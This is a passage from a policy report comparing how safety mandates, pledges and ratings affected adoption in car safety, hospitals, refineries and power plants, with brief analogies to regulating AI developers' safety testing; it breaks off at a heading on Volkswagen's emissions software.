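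Car buyers can weigh the cost of a safety feature that mainly protects them, but they will tend to spend too little on features that protect pedestrians and people in other cars. Maheshri and colleagues think those benefits to others would have to be implausibly large to justify a mandate. That is easier to accept for a lane warning than for brakes that detect pedestrians, since pedestrians have no say in which car a driver buys. AI developers' safety practices are more like the brakes, because a severe accident would mostly harm people who are not the developers' customers.

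### The emergency braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. Carmakers introduced it in model year 2006, but nine years later it was standard on only 6% of new models. In 2016, IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 carmakers to promise it voluntarily.

According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), each participating company committed to fitting automatic braking to at least 95% of its cars and lighter trucks, up to 8,500 pounds, by 2023. The same target would cover vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, including large pickups and vans, by 2026.

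All 20 companies kept the promise, each fitting the system to at least 95% of its vehicles by the end of 2023, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Only five make vehicles in the heavier group for the US market. Of these, Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan met the second target early, and Stellantis met it with vehicles built in the year to August 2026. HLDI's figure of 78% for model year 2023 is lower mainly because it counts models rather than vehicles sold and includes heavier vehicles whose deadline had not yet passed.

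The pledge's braking standard was easy to meet. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that approached an obstacle at 25 mph and hit it at 15 could pass. Carmakers also had to attest that their collision warnings met some of NHTSA's timing requirements. The pledge set no standard for detecting pedestrians.

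The pledge produced near-universal automatic braking at least six years before carmakers were due to comply with NHTSA's rule, at least partly because the pledge's standard was far lower. A rule with that same standard might have taken effect much sooner. The stability control mandate went from proposal to covering every new car in five years. At that pace, a braking rule proposed in 2016 would have applied to all new cars by 2021, two years before the pledge's first deadline. NHTSA might not have matched that pace, because far fewer cars had automatic braking in 2016 than had stability control in 2006.

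### The rule that followed

Congress ordered NHTSA in 2021 to set minimum standards for automatic braking. The final rule, published in May 2024, is closer to a technology-forcing one. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), it requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also engage automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent. The pledge's tests went up to only 25 mph, and a car at 62 mph has about six times as much kinetic energy as it does at that speed.

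NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. The agency gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply and small manufacturers another year. Carrier Management (2024) reports that IIHS president David Harkey welcomed the rule but called the long wait unnecessary. IIHS had asked for a pedestrian standard because its research found that existing systems worked poorly in the dark.

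Carmakers objected that the standard was too hard to meet, and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider it in June 2024. NHTSA made small changes that November. The group sued in January 2025, claiming that compliance was practically impossible with available technology. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

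In November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to move the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the 2029 date stands until NHTSA finishes the amendment. The agency said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also worried that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would make them illegal to sell, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*.

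Safety groups doubt that carmakers need more time. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) points out that 90% of new cars already have some automatic braking and that carmakers had almost three years left to comply. But most of those cars have it because of a pledge that a car could meet by slowing down a little. The 90% figure shows how widely the basic feature has spread, not how many cars could pass the 2024 tests.

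The time carmakers have to comply has grown at every stage. NHTSA's 2023 draft would have allowed about three years after adoption, as Maheshri and colleagues note. The final rule allowed more than five, and the amendment would allow more than seven. If the new date holds, carmakers will have to meet the full standard 25 model years after they first sold the feature and ten years after Congress asked for a rule. The pledge may have made this delay easier to defend, because NHTSA can say that nearly every new car already brakes automatically. But without the pledge, most new cars would have lacked even basic automatic braking for several more years.

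### Crash ratings

Safety ratings put more pressure on carmakers than the market alone, but less than a mandate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) runs its own crash tests on new cars and publishes the results, which buyers consult and carmakers use in advertising. It cannot ban a car that does badly, but it can toughen a test without years of rulemaking.

Cars now seem to improve faster in response to new tests. In IIHS's oldest frontal crash test, which began in 1995, the share of tested vehicles with a good rating rose by an average of 2 percentage points a year. In a harder frontal test that began in 2012, it rose by 6 points a year. HLDI's Matt Moore credits the growing value of ratings in marketing. But the comparison may exaggerate the change. If HLDI averaged over each test's whole life, the older test's average covers 23 years, so it could not have been much above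 4 points a year even if the share had risen from zero to 100%.

Ratings have also pushed automatic braking well beyond what carmakers promised in 2016. IIHS began to rate pedestrian detection in 2019 and later added night tests. In 2024 it replaced its original braking test with one at higher speeds, with a motorcycle and a lorry trailer added as targets. IIHS says that many current systems perform far better than the pledge required and can usually detect pedestrians. IIHS is judging the effect of its own programme, but NHTSA had no automatic braking standard in force in those years that could explain the improvement.

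The government's ratings have proved easier to delay. NHTSA awards new cars up to five stars under a separate programme, and in September 2025 it postponed an update by a year at carmakers' request. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation had complained that carmakers had too little time to redesign vehicles and that very few would earn the top ratings. Carmakers have little reason to improve when most cars already score well, so the delay removed some of the pressure the update was meant to create.

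## In which other industries did mandates speed up practice, and where did they delay it?

Carmakers were already selling most of their new safety features when regulators intervened. Hospitals, oil refineries and power stations offer a wider range of cases, including some in which a rule held back a better technology. Mandates seem to have worked fastest where a usable technology existed and the law guaranteed demand for it or helped to pay for it. They caused delay where they prescribed design details or exempted equipment already in use.

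### Electronic health records

In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid American hospitals to install certified electronic record systems and use them in specified ways. Later, hospitals that fell short received smaller annual increases in their payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, according to CMS (2016), the federal agency that runs Medicare. The law was part subsidy and part mandate, because a hospital could still lawfully keep paper records and accept the loss.

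Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible for the payments, so researchers could use psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals as a comparison group. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha followed 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Their data came from a survey sent to the chief executive of every hospital in the country.

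The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the HITECH Act payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly gain went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. AJMC's *HITECH Act Resulted in Significant Gains in EHR Adoption in Hospitals* (2017) reports that Adler-Milstein and Jha credit the law with the difference between the 11-point increase at eligible hospitals and the 3.2-point increase at ineligible ones, or about 8 points a year.

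This difference-in-differences estimate measures the speed of adoption rather than its level, so it accounts for eligible hospitals already adopting faster. But those hospitals were also further along the early part of the adoption curve, where adoption speeds up, so the estimate probably includes some acceleration that would have happened without the law.

A rough check suggests that the error is not large. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR adoption gap between MU eligible, non-eligible hospitals 'growing'* reports a separate study in which 11.8% of eligible hospitals had at least a basic system in 2009 and 58.5% had one in 2013. A logistic curve starting at 11.8% and initially rising 3.2 points a year reaches only 31% by 2013. By this estimate, the law had added about 27 points by then and put hospitals nearly four years ahead of where they would have been without it. The calculation combines figures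 from two studies, which may not have counted electronic records in the same way.

The same hospitals faced the payments, the penalty and the certification standard, so the comparison measures their combined effect. To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers would need hospitals that faced it without being offered payments. The government had paid hospitals about $21 billion by 2017. If the law added 8 percentage points a year to adoption for five years, it led roughly 1,700 hospitals to switch, at a cost of about $12 million each. That figure is high partly because the government also paid hospitals that would have switched anyway. Adler-Milstein thought it too early to say whether the programme was good value, though she expected it to look worthwhile within a decade.

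Payment didn't work equally well on everyone. According to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations*, 98% of hospitals took part in the programme, compared with 60% of eligible office-based providers. Anzalone, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*, found that certified systems were nearly universal in hospitals by 2023. Comprehensive systems, which also cover functions such as ordering and decision support, were less widespread, rising from 2% of hospitals in 2008 to 75% in 2020. Rural hospitals, which have thinner margins and fewer technical staff, were as much as 25 percentage points behind urban ones in 2016. About half of hospitals answered the survey each year, and if better-equipped hospitals were more likely to reply, the true shares are lower.

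### Lead in petrol

Refiners used to add lead to petrol because it was a cheap way to raise octane, the property that stops fuel from igniting too early in an engine. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited lead to an average of 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol from November 1982, then cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. A complete ban for motor vehicles followed in 1996.

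Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, studied how refineries replaced the octane that lead had provided. They followed 378 refineries, nearly all of those in the United States, from 1971 to 1995 and recorded whether and when each one installed isomerisation equipment, which raises octane without lead. The equipment suits this kind of study because it had almost no other purpose and could be added to a refinery of any size at any time. A small unit cost about $2.6 million in 1986, which is modest for the industry. In all, 63 refineries installed it.

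Kerr and Newell estimated a hazard rate, the chance that a refinery without the equipment would install it in a given year:

h = h0 × exp(βX)

Here h0 is the adoption rate for a typical refinery, X is a condition such as the strictness of the lead limit, and β measures how much that condition matters. The researchers set strictness at zero for unregulated petrol and at 10 for petrol with virtually no lead. Strictness had a β of 0.33, and exp(0.33) is about 1.4, so each step up the scale raised the adoption rate by about 40%. They concluded that the rules could explain virtually all of the adoption in those years. They also found no sign that refineries learned from earlier adopters, which suggests that refiners already knew about the equipment but had lacked a reason to buy it.

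The form of the rule affected which refineries moved first. From late 1982 to the end of 1987, a refinery that used less lead than its limit could sell the unused allowance to another refinery. Refineries that could cut lead cheaply had a reason to cut more than the law required, while those with high costs could buy allowances instead of equipment. If each refinery has to meet the limit by itself, high-cost refineries must cut lead too. As this theory predicts, Kerr and Newell found that the gap in adoption between low-cost and high-cost refineries was much wider when refineries could trade allowances, mainly because small, simple refineries held back.

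Their evidence on trading is weaker than their evidence on strictness. They counted 1971 to 1978, before any lead limit constrained refineries, as flexible years, so part of the pattern may reflect the absence of a rule. But when they tested different dates for the change in behaviour, the best fit was the end of 1987, when trading stopped.

Trading lead credits therefore made the transition cheaper without making every refinery adopt sooner. That is acceptable for lead, because the total amount in the air matters more than which refinery's gasoline it came from. It would make less sense for AI developers' safety practices, because a developer that bought credit for another company's evaluations would still be releasing untested models.

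### Catalytic converters and the fuel they needed

The Clean Air Act of 1970, a technology-forcing law, put catalytic converters on most new American cars by 1975. Lead destroys converters, so these cars needed unleaded petrol. Carmakers could not sell converters until drivers could buy the fuel, and fuel companies had little reason to supply it until cars needed it. The EPA solved this by requiring all but the smallest petrol retailers to offer unleaded petrol from July 1974, just before the 1975 models went on sale. Each industry could then invest knowing that regulation also bound the other.

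The rule for new cars also helped remove lead from petrol. According to Kerr and Newell, a large part of the eventual reduction came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that could use only unleaded petrol. That part of the reduction could happen only as fast as drivers replaced their cars, whatever limits the EPA set for refineries.

Carmakers met the full emission standards much later than Congress had planned. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) trace the changes in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. The 90% cut was originally due by 1975 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide and by 1976 for nitrogen oxides. In 1973 carmakers received easier interim standards for the 1975 model year. In 1977 Congress moved the deadline for hydrocarbons to 1980 and the deadlines for the other two pollutants to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, which lowered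 the required cut from 90% to about 75%. The law brought in the catalytic converter within five years, but the full standards took about a decade.

Even so, the mandate almost certainly achieved far more than the market would have. A driver who pays for a converter gets very little of the cleaner air, so few would have bought one voluntarily. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, judges that carmakers would probably not have tackled air pollution without regulation. She adds that engineers later used electronics to keep improving combustion for its own sake. This helped turn the car into a computerised machine, which nobody had planned in 1970.

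Carmakers delivered catalytic converters in five years but took decades to deliver airbags. Lee and colleagues treat the two cases as close to a natural experiment, since the same companies fought both sets of rules in the same years. The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave had earlier attributed the difference to the regulators. They argued that the EPA needed an act of Congress to delay its deadlines, while NHTSA could postpone its own, so carmakers gained more by fighting NHTSA. Lee and colleagues reply that this treats the technologies as equally ready, when they differed in complexity and in how closely carmakers had to work with suppliers. Both explanations could be true, but a deadline set by Congress is only somewhat harder to move than one set by an agency, as the 1977 amendments and the later extension for train control show.

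The courts also did not require clean air regulators to prove that their limits were feasible, a requirement that slows OSHA's workplace standards. Johnson recounts that in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld limits on factories and power stations that no feasible technology could yet meet.

### The headlamps that US rules did not allow

An adaptive headlamp lights the road like a high beam but dims the parts of the beam that would dazzle other drivers. For years, carmakers could sell these lamps in Europe and Japan but not in the United States. US rules defined two fixed beams, a high beam for open road and a low beam with strict limits on light wherever other vehicles might be. The adaptive beam fitted neither definition because it changes shape continuously and can be brighter than a legal low beam when other cars are near.

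Toyota had been petitioning for US approval of adaptive driving beam headlights since 2013, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Advanced Headlights Approved By NHTSA* (2022). NHTSA proposed a rule change in October 2018. In November 2021 Congress ordered the agency to finish, and the final rule followed in February 2022, about nine years after Toyota first asked. SEMA's *NHTSA Issues Final Rule Allowing Adaptive Driving Beam Headlights* (2022) dates European permission to 2006, about 16 years before the US rule, while Ratchet+Wrench puts the gap only at more than a decade.

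NHTSA had some reason to be careful. Drivers had long complained to it about glare, and a headlamp that fails to detect an oncoming car will dazzle that car's driver. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022), NHTSA says it considered using the European rules but found their road test too subjective for an American standard. Carmakers wanted it to adopt an industry test instead, so that they would not have to build special hardware for one country. After running more tests, NHTSA moved closer to the industry version but still required the lamps to be tested on real curves.

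The harm from the delay is unknown. In 2014, 29% of US road deaths happened in the dark on unlit roads, but alcohol and tiredness contributed to many of those crashes. NHTSA said it could not quantify the benefits of adaptive beams. The effect on what carmakers sold is clearer, because high-beam assist, which only switches between the two legal beams, spread to most new models without a mandate while the more capable adaptive beams stayed off the market.

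The old headlight standard caused delay even though it specified a kind of result, the amount of light at particular points, rather than equipment. Its writers had assumed that a beam stays still. Lee and colleagues note that a standard modelled on one prototype can end up requiring that prototype, even when it is worded as a performance target. Regulators can reduce this risk by stating the standard's purpose (enough light on the road, and little enough in other people's eyes) and by reviewing the test methods on a fixed schedule. They would still need a test that a court would accept as objective, and NHTSA spent much of its time on that problem.

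### Scrubbers that became cheaper but not better

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, from the exhaust of a coal-fired power station. Under the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, most new coal plants had to remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide, or 70% if their emissions were already low. Congress's political reason for the rule was to protect jobs in states that mined high-sulphur coal. Without it, power companies could have met the emission limits by switching to low-sulphur coal.

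In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, Popp (2001) matched patents for sulphur control with data on the cost and performance of individual scrubbers. He found that inventions patented before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but did not help them remove more sulphur, while those patented in the 1990s made scrubbers cheaper to run and helped them remove more sulphur.

Popp attributes the difference to the incentives each law created. A plant required to remove 90% of its sulphur dioxide gained nothing by removing 95%, and showing that 95% was possible might have encouraged regulators to require it. The only profitable improvement was a cheaper way to reach 90%. The 1990 amendments replaced the fixed percentage with tradable allowances for each ton emitted, so every extra ton a scrubber removed gave its owner one more allowance to sell or one fewer to buy.

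Inventors were no more active under the new law. Patents on sulphur control peaked in the early 1980s, under the old rule, and did not recover after 1990, but the direction of the work changed. The new law also let power companies cut emissions without scrubbers. In 1995 scrubbing accounted for only 45% of the reduction in emissions, and the rest came from changing fuels, such as switching to the low-sulphur coal that the 1977 rule had made unattractive.

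Popp's comparison is limited because only one industry went through the change, at one date, while other pressures were also shifting. In 1987, for example, the EPA began requiring permit applicants to consider the most stringent available control first, which could have encouraged better scrubbers before the 1990 law did. The patents also differ greatly in value, so his results describe an average invention.

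The older rules did lead to some innovation. Johnson credits them with the first commercially viable scrubbers of about 90% efficiency, around 1980. Hounshell, one of Lee's co-authors, and other colleagues found a similar pattern for nitrogen oxides from power plants. In Japan, Germany and the United States, new control technologies appeared only after governments had imposed strict rules. A strict rule can create a market for a product, but a fixed pass mark then limits how far the product improves. A pass mark for safety evaluations of AI models could have the same effect, encouraging developers to look for cheaper ways to pass instead of making their models safer.

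### Sparing the equipment already in use

Congress set stricter standards for new power plants than for old ones because it expected retrofitting to be expensive, as Popp explains. A "grandfather clause" in the 1977 amendments exempted older plants from the new standards, according to the Mercatus Center.

Economists object that setting stricter standards for new plants gives owners a reason to keep old ones running. A company that replaces an old plant has to pay for a scrubber that the old plant doesn't need, so the stricter the standards for new plants, the cheaper repair becomes by comparison. An old plant that was modified or rebuilt also had to meet the standards for new plants, so its owner might put off even an improvement that would have reduced pollution.

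This reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect is hard to establish because fuel prices and demand for electricity also influence when plants close. Later policy at least shows how much pollution the focus on new plants had left uncontrolled. The allowance programme of 1990 covered existing plants, starting with 263 of the dirtiest in 1995 and expanding to more than 2,000 in 2000. It capped emissions in 2000 at about half the industry's 1980 level, which was measured ten years after the first Clean Air Act standards.

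Exempting existing equipment can still be a reasonable compromise to get a law passed, especially if the exemption ends. The lead rules included an exemption for small refineries. In 1979 the smallest could use 2.65 grams of lead per gallon across all their petrol, more than five times the standard limit of 0.5 grams. The EPA removed the last of these concessions in July 1983, so a small refiner could delay its investment for a few years but could not avoid the rule permanently.

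The EU AI Act's extra time for models released before August 2025 also ends in August 2027. It probably gives developers little reason to keep old models in service, because competition forces them to replace a model much sooner than a power company replaces a plant. An exemption for small developers would be more worrying if it had no end date, since a company could plan to stay below the threshold.

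### Waiting for the final rule

A company may also delay because it expects the rule to change. Kerr and Newell's model of the refineries shows why this can be rational. A refinery should install the equipment once:

V ≥ rC - dC/dt

V is the value of having the equipment for one year, C is its price, r is the interest rate, and dC/dt is the change in price over the year, which is negative when the price falls. The right-hand side is what the refinery saves by waiting a year, which is the interest plus any fall in price.

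With an interest rate of 4%, the average in Kerr and Newell's data, a refinery would save about $104,000 in interest by waiting a year to buy a $2.6 million unit. It would save about $39,000 more because the equipment's price fell by around 1.5% a year. So if the unit was worth more than about $143,000 a year, the refinery should have bought it at once. But most of the unit's value depended on a binding limit on lead. The EPA scheduled its limits for refineries to begin in 1975, then postponed them until 1979. For those four years, a refinery that knew it would eventually need the equipment could still save money by waiting.

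A company that gives a rule only a 50% chance of surviving also has less reason to prepare for it. Johnson notes that in the 1970s even companies that faced regulation pressed the government to settle the rules, because uncertainty could be worse than the rules. The repeated reversals over airbags similarly reduced carmakers' incentive to prepare.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for the others because postponed investments leave little trace in the data. Firms also have an interest in blaming regulatory uncertainty for delays when they simply don't want to pay. Still, the logic suggests that a modest rule with a firm date may bring faster change than an ambitious one that companies expect legislators to soften.

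### Comparing the cases

The table counts years from the law or first requirement. "Comparison" is how well researchers can separate the rule's effect from what would have happened anyway.

| Case | Was the technology ready? | Form of the rule | Main mechanism | Years to near-universal adoption | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic health records | Yes, but few hospitals had it | Method: certified systems, used in set ways | Shared cost | About 10, to over 90% of hospitals | Good: ineligible hospitals, though of different types |
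| Lead-free petrol | Yes | Result: grams per gallon, tradable for five years | Ready technology, certain demand | 12 to the 0.1-gram limit, 22 to the ban | Fair: many refineries, but no unregulated group |
| Catalytic converters | Only experimentally | Result: grams per mile | Certain demand in two industries | 5 to 83% of new cars, 11 to all the full standards | Weak, but adoption without a rule would have been close to zero |
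| Adaptive headlamps | Yes, on sale abroad | Result in wording, method in effect | Frozen specification | Not reached; permission took about 16 after Europe's | Fair: other countries, for the date of permission only |
| Scrubbers on new plants | Not fully: commercially viable ones of about 90% efficiency came around 1980 | Result: a fixed percentage | No reward for exceeding the standard | Not applicable: new plants only | Fair: one industry before and after 1990 |
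| Old power plants | Yes, but expensive to retrofit | Exemption | Incumbents spared | Not reached | Weak: mostly economic reasoning |

Ready technology did not guarantee quick adoption. American drivers waited longer for adaptive headlamps, which were already on sale in other countries, than for catalytic converters, which carmakers had barely developed when Congress acted. Rules that specify results seem to work better than rules that specify methods, though the health records programme succeeded with detailed requirements and scrubber technology stagnated under a numerical target. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of a rule's form from the effects of industry, cost and politics.

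These cases are also a selected sample. People remember catalytic converters because they worked. Lee and colleagues mention another popular example, the ban on aerosols containing ozone-damaging gases, after which companies invented spray pumps cheaper than the cans they replaced. Failures become famous only when something makes the loss visible. Americans could see that Europeans had better headlamps, but if every country had banned them, nobody would have known what was missing. Legislators also tend to mandate a technology when engineers have already told them it is nearly within reach, which makes mandates look more powerful than they are.

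The success rate among famous cases is therefore weak evidence of a new mandate's chances. Reviews that cover an agency's rules over a whole period, such as GAO's review of workplace standards and Mashaw and Harfst's of major car safety rules, are a better guide, and their findings are less encouraging.

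## Does required compliance change what firms do?

Most of the duties in the AI laws are procedures and tests, which achieve little unless people carry them out properly. A catalytic converter, by contrast, cleans exhaust whatever its maker thinks of the law that requires it. Hospitals, lorry operators and carmakers have complied quickly with rules requiring similar procedures and tests, but the harm that regulators wanted to reduce sometimes fell a great deal and sometimes hardly at all.

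### Surgical checklists in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity. The first study of it, published in 2009, covered eight hospitals around the world. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7% (recounted in Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014). The WHO estimated that the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of the study's publication.

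Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, the share of operations in which they used a checklist. The ministry did not require them to use one, but they responded as if it had. All 101 hospitals in the study had a checklist by September 2010, and more than a third of them introduced it in April of that year. Hospitals across the province reported using it in 92% of operations that spring and never in less than 98% afterwards. Judged by adoption alone, the policy worked faster than any of the car safety rules.

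Urbach and colleagues compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterwards, leaving out the three months on either side of the change. Deaths in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could explain both changes. No single hospital had a statistically significant fall in deaths.

### Why didn't deaths fall further?

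The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Urbach and colleagues reject low statistical power as an explanation because they studied more than 200,000 operations, and they are right about a benefit as large as the one in 2009. Their estimate of the change in the odds of death ranges from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, far from a halving. But if the checklist cut deaths by 10%, a study of this size would have had only about an even chance of producing a statistically significant result. The fall they observed, if real, meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

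Hospitals may also have complied only on paper. They reported their own figures, usually relying on a nurse or other coordinator to note whether the team had completed the checklist. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the results in an editorial, which The Hospitalist summarised as *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. That comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, since teams may skip items when a patient is already in danger.

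The rollout was also hurried. Ontario did not require team training, and *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* links the weak result to "little organized implementation". But 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, which were presumably keener, did no better than late adopters, and longer study periods gave similar results.

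South Carolina put more effort into implementation than Ontario did. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe a twelve-part programme, led by clinicians and executives in each hospital, to change how surgical teams behave. Deaths fell by 22%, slightly more than the largest fall compatible with Ontario's figures. But hospitals joined voluntarily, so those that took part may have been the most determined to improve. Scotland's programme avoids that problem because it covered every acute hospital. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths there, with no similar improvement among non-surgical patients. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, which may explain much of the fall.

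Finally, the checklist itself may do less than the early studies suggested. Staff in those studies knew that researchers were watching, and most of the studies had no comparison group. Hospitals with good results were also more likely to publish them. As of 2014, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. Most likely, the 2009 study overstated the benefit and many Ontario teams used the checklist superficially. Without an independent record of what happened in the operating rooms, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

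### Sepsis protocols in New York

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they receive antibiotics early. In 2013, after a 12-year-old boy died of it, New York required hospitals to adopt protocols for recognising and treating sepsis, including giving antibiotics within three hours. Hospitals also had to train their staff and report to the state how often they followed the protocol and what happened to the patients.

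*Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Kahn, Davis and colleagues, 2019) compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, using about a million admissions to 509 hospitals. Mortality among sepsis patients fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states, so a simple difference-in-differences estimate is a reduction of 1.4 percentage points.

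The researchers' own estimate is larger, because death rates had been falling more slowly in New York than elsewhere before the rules. They projected each group's earlier trend forward, adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, and compared New York's departure from its projection with the other states' departure from theirs. By the tenth quarter, New York's death rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 5.4. Their estimates average about 2.2 points over the ten quarters, which would mean roughly 4,100 fewer deaths in two and a half years, compared with about 2,600 under the simple estimate.

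Readers should be cautious because the estimated effect was already 2.0 points in April to June 2013, although New York issued the rules only in May. Hospitals may have started early, or something else may have reduced deaths at about the same time. The result held up when Kahn and colleagues moved the starting date back by six months. When they compared New York only with states whose earlier trends resembled its own, the estimate was similar but no longer statistically significant. New York also had more room to improve, so the rules may mainly have corrected poor care.

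Even so, the evidence of real change is stronger in New York than in Ontario, although New York's reported compliance was much lower. According to *Decoding Sepsis*, the share of New York patients who received all the three-hour steps rose from 53.4% to 64.7% over 27 months. A regulator who looked only at compliance rates would have judged Ontario's policy more successful.

A mandate for sepsis care can also produce mostly paperwork. *Sepsis: personalization v protocolization?* reports that Medicare's national sepsis measure requires emergency departments to document as many as 141 tasks for one patient, which can take up to three hours. A systematic review found no good evidence that the measure improves survival. It may still help some patients, but the documentation certainly takes staff time.

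### Lorry drivers' electronic logs

US law limits how long lorry drivers can work, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which they could easily falsify. From December 2017, the Department of Transportation required nearly all heavy lorries to carry electronic logs. The department had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

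Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller examined four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many large operators had installed the monitoring devices years before the mandate, so the researchers compared small operators that had waited with some of these large ones. After the mandate, operators with a single lorry had 43% fewer violations of the hours limits but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Crashes among small operators did not fall and may have risen.

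The researchers' explanation is that drivers earn more by covering more miles, so a driver who can no longer extend the working day has a reason to drive faster. The log recorded hours accurately, but hours were only a stand-in for safety, and research has linked fatal crashes more strongly to speeding and similar behaviour than to tiredness.

An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* disputes this reading. He found that speeding violations fell sharply across the industry after strict enforcement began in April 2018, and he credits the tracking systems that many companies installed along with the logs, which show managers how fast a lorry is going. His figures cover the whole industry, though, so they could hide a rise among the smallest operators. The Department of Transportation has said that other changes over the same period make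 the mandate's effect on safety difficult to isolate, FreightWaves reports in *DOT*. Balthrop's study also covers less than nine months under the mandate. Balthrop claims only that the mandate "did not immediately achieve its goal", according to the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*.

People do not always cancel out the benefits of a safety rule by taking more risks. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving in response to safer cars, but the safety devices saved far more lives than the riskier driving took. Those devices protect people in a crash however they drive, whereas an electronic log works only if drivers respond by resting more without taking new risks.

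### The crash test with one dummy

From September 1994, new US car models had to pass a side-impact test that used only one type of crash dummy. To save money, the government had built the dummy from parts of an older one the size of an average American man of the 1960s, about 5 feet 8 inches tall and 170 pounds. By 1994, almost half of licensed drivers were women.

Jane Wu's *Measurement for Dummies?* (2025) uses this odd choice to test whether carmakers improved safety in general or only for people built like the dummy. Wu analysed more than 29,000 crashes from 1991 to 2007. As an earlier version of the paper (Wu, 2022) explains, carmakers redesign a model only every four or five years, so some could respond to the new test at once while others had to wait. Wu could therefore compare redesigned and older models on the road at the same time.

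The risk of death fell by about 72% for people close to the size of the crash-test dummy and by about 41% for everyone else, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard*. These averages combine two kinds of company. Some reduced deaths by about 54% across occupants of all sizes. Others reduced deaths by 63% for people of the dummy's size, with no statistically significant improvement for anyone else.

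The companies that protected everyone had a record of fixing safety problems before the government ordered a recall, and their earlier patents drew heavily on the science of measurement and testing. Neither trait was enough on its own. Companies without a strong testing culture tended to add steel and padding, which made cars about 39 pounds heavier and lowered fuel economy by roughly one mile per gallon. Companies with more expertise could show that lighter materials worked.

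The legal minimum may not have caused most of the improvement. Wu's interviews indicate that regulators set it low enough for essentially every car to pass. But regulators had also announced a faster version of the test for the government's public safety ratings, which began to include it in 1996. Carmakers that already met the legal standard therefore still had a reason to improve, so the dummy study is evidence about a mandate combined with public ratings.

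Updating the test has taken decades. NHTSA first added a small female dummy in its later side-impact rule, which in practice required side airbags. Vogel (2026) objects that the female dummies now in use match a small teenager and are scaled-down male dummies that lack important features of women's bodies. The Department of Transportation approved a more realistic design in November 2025, but carmakers might not use it widely.

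### Volkswagen's emissions software

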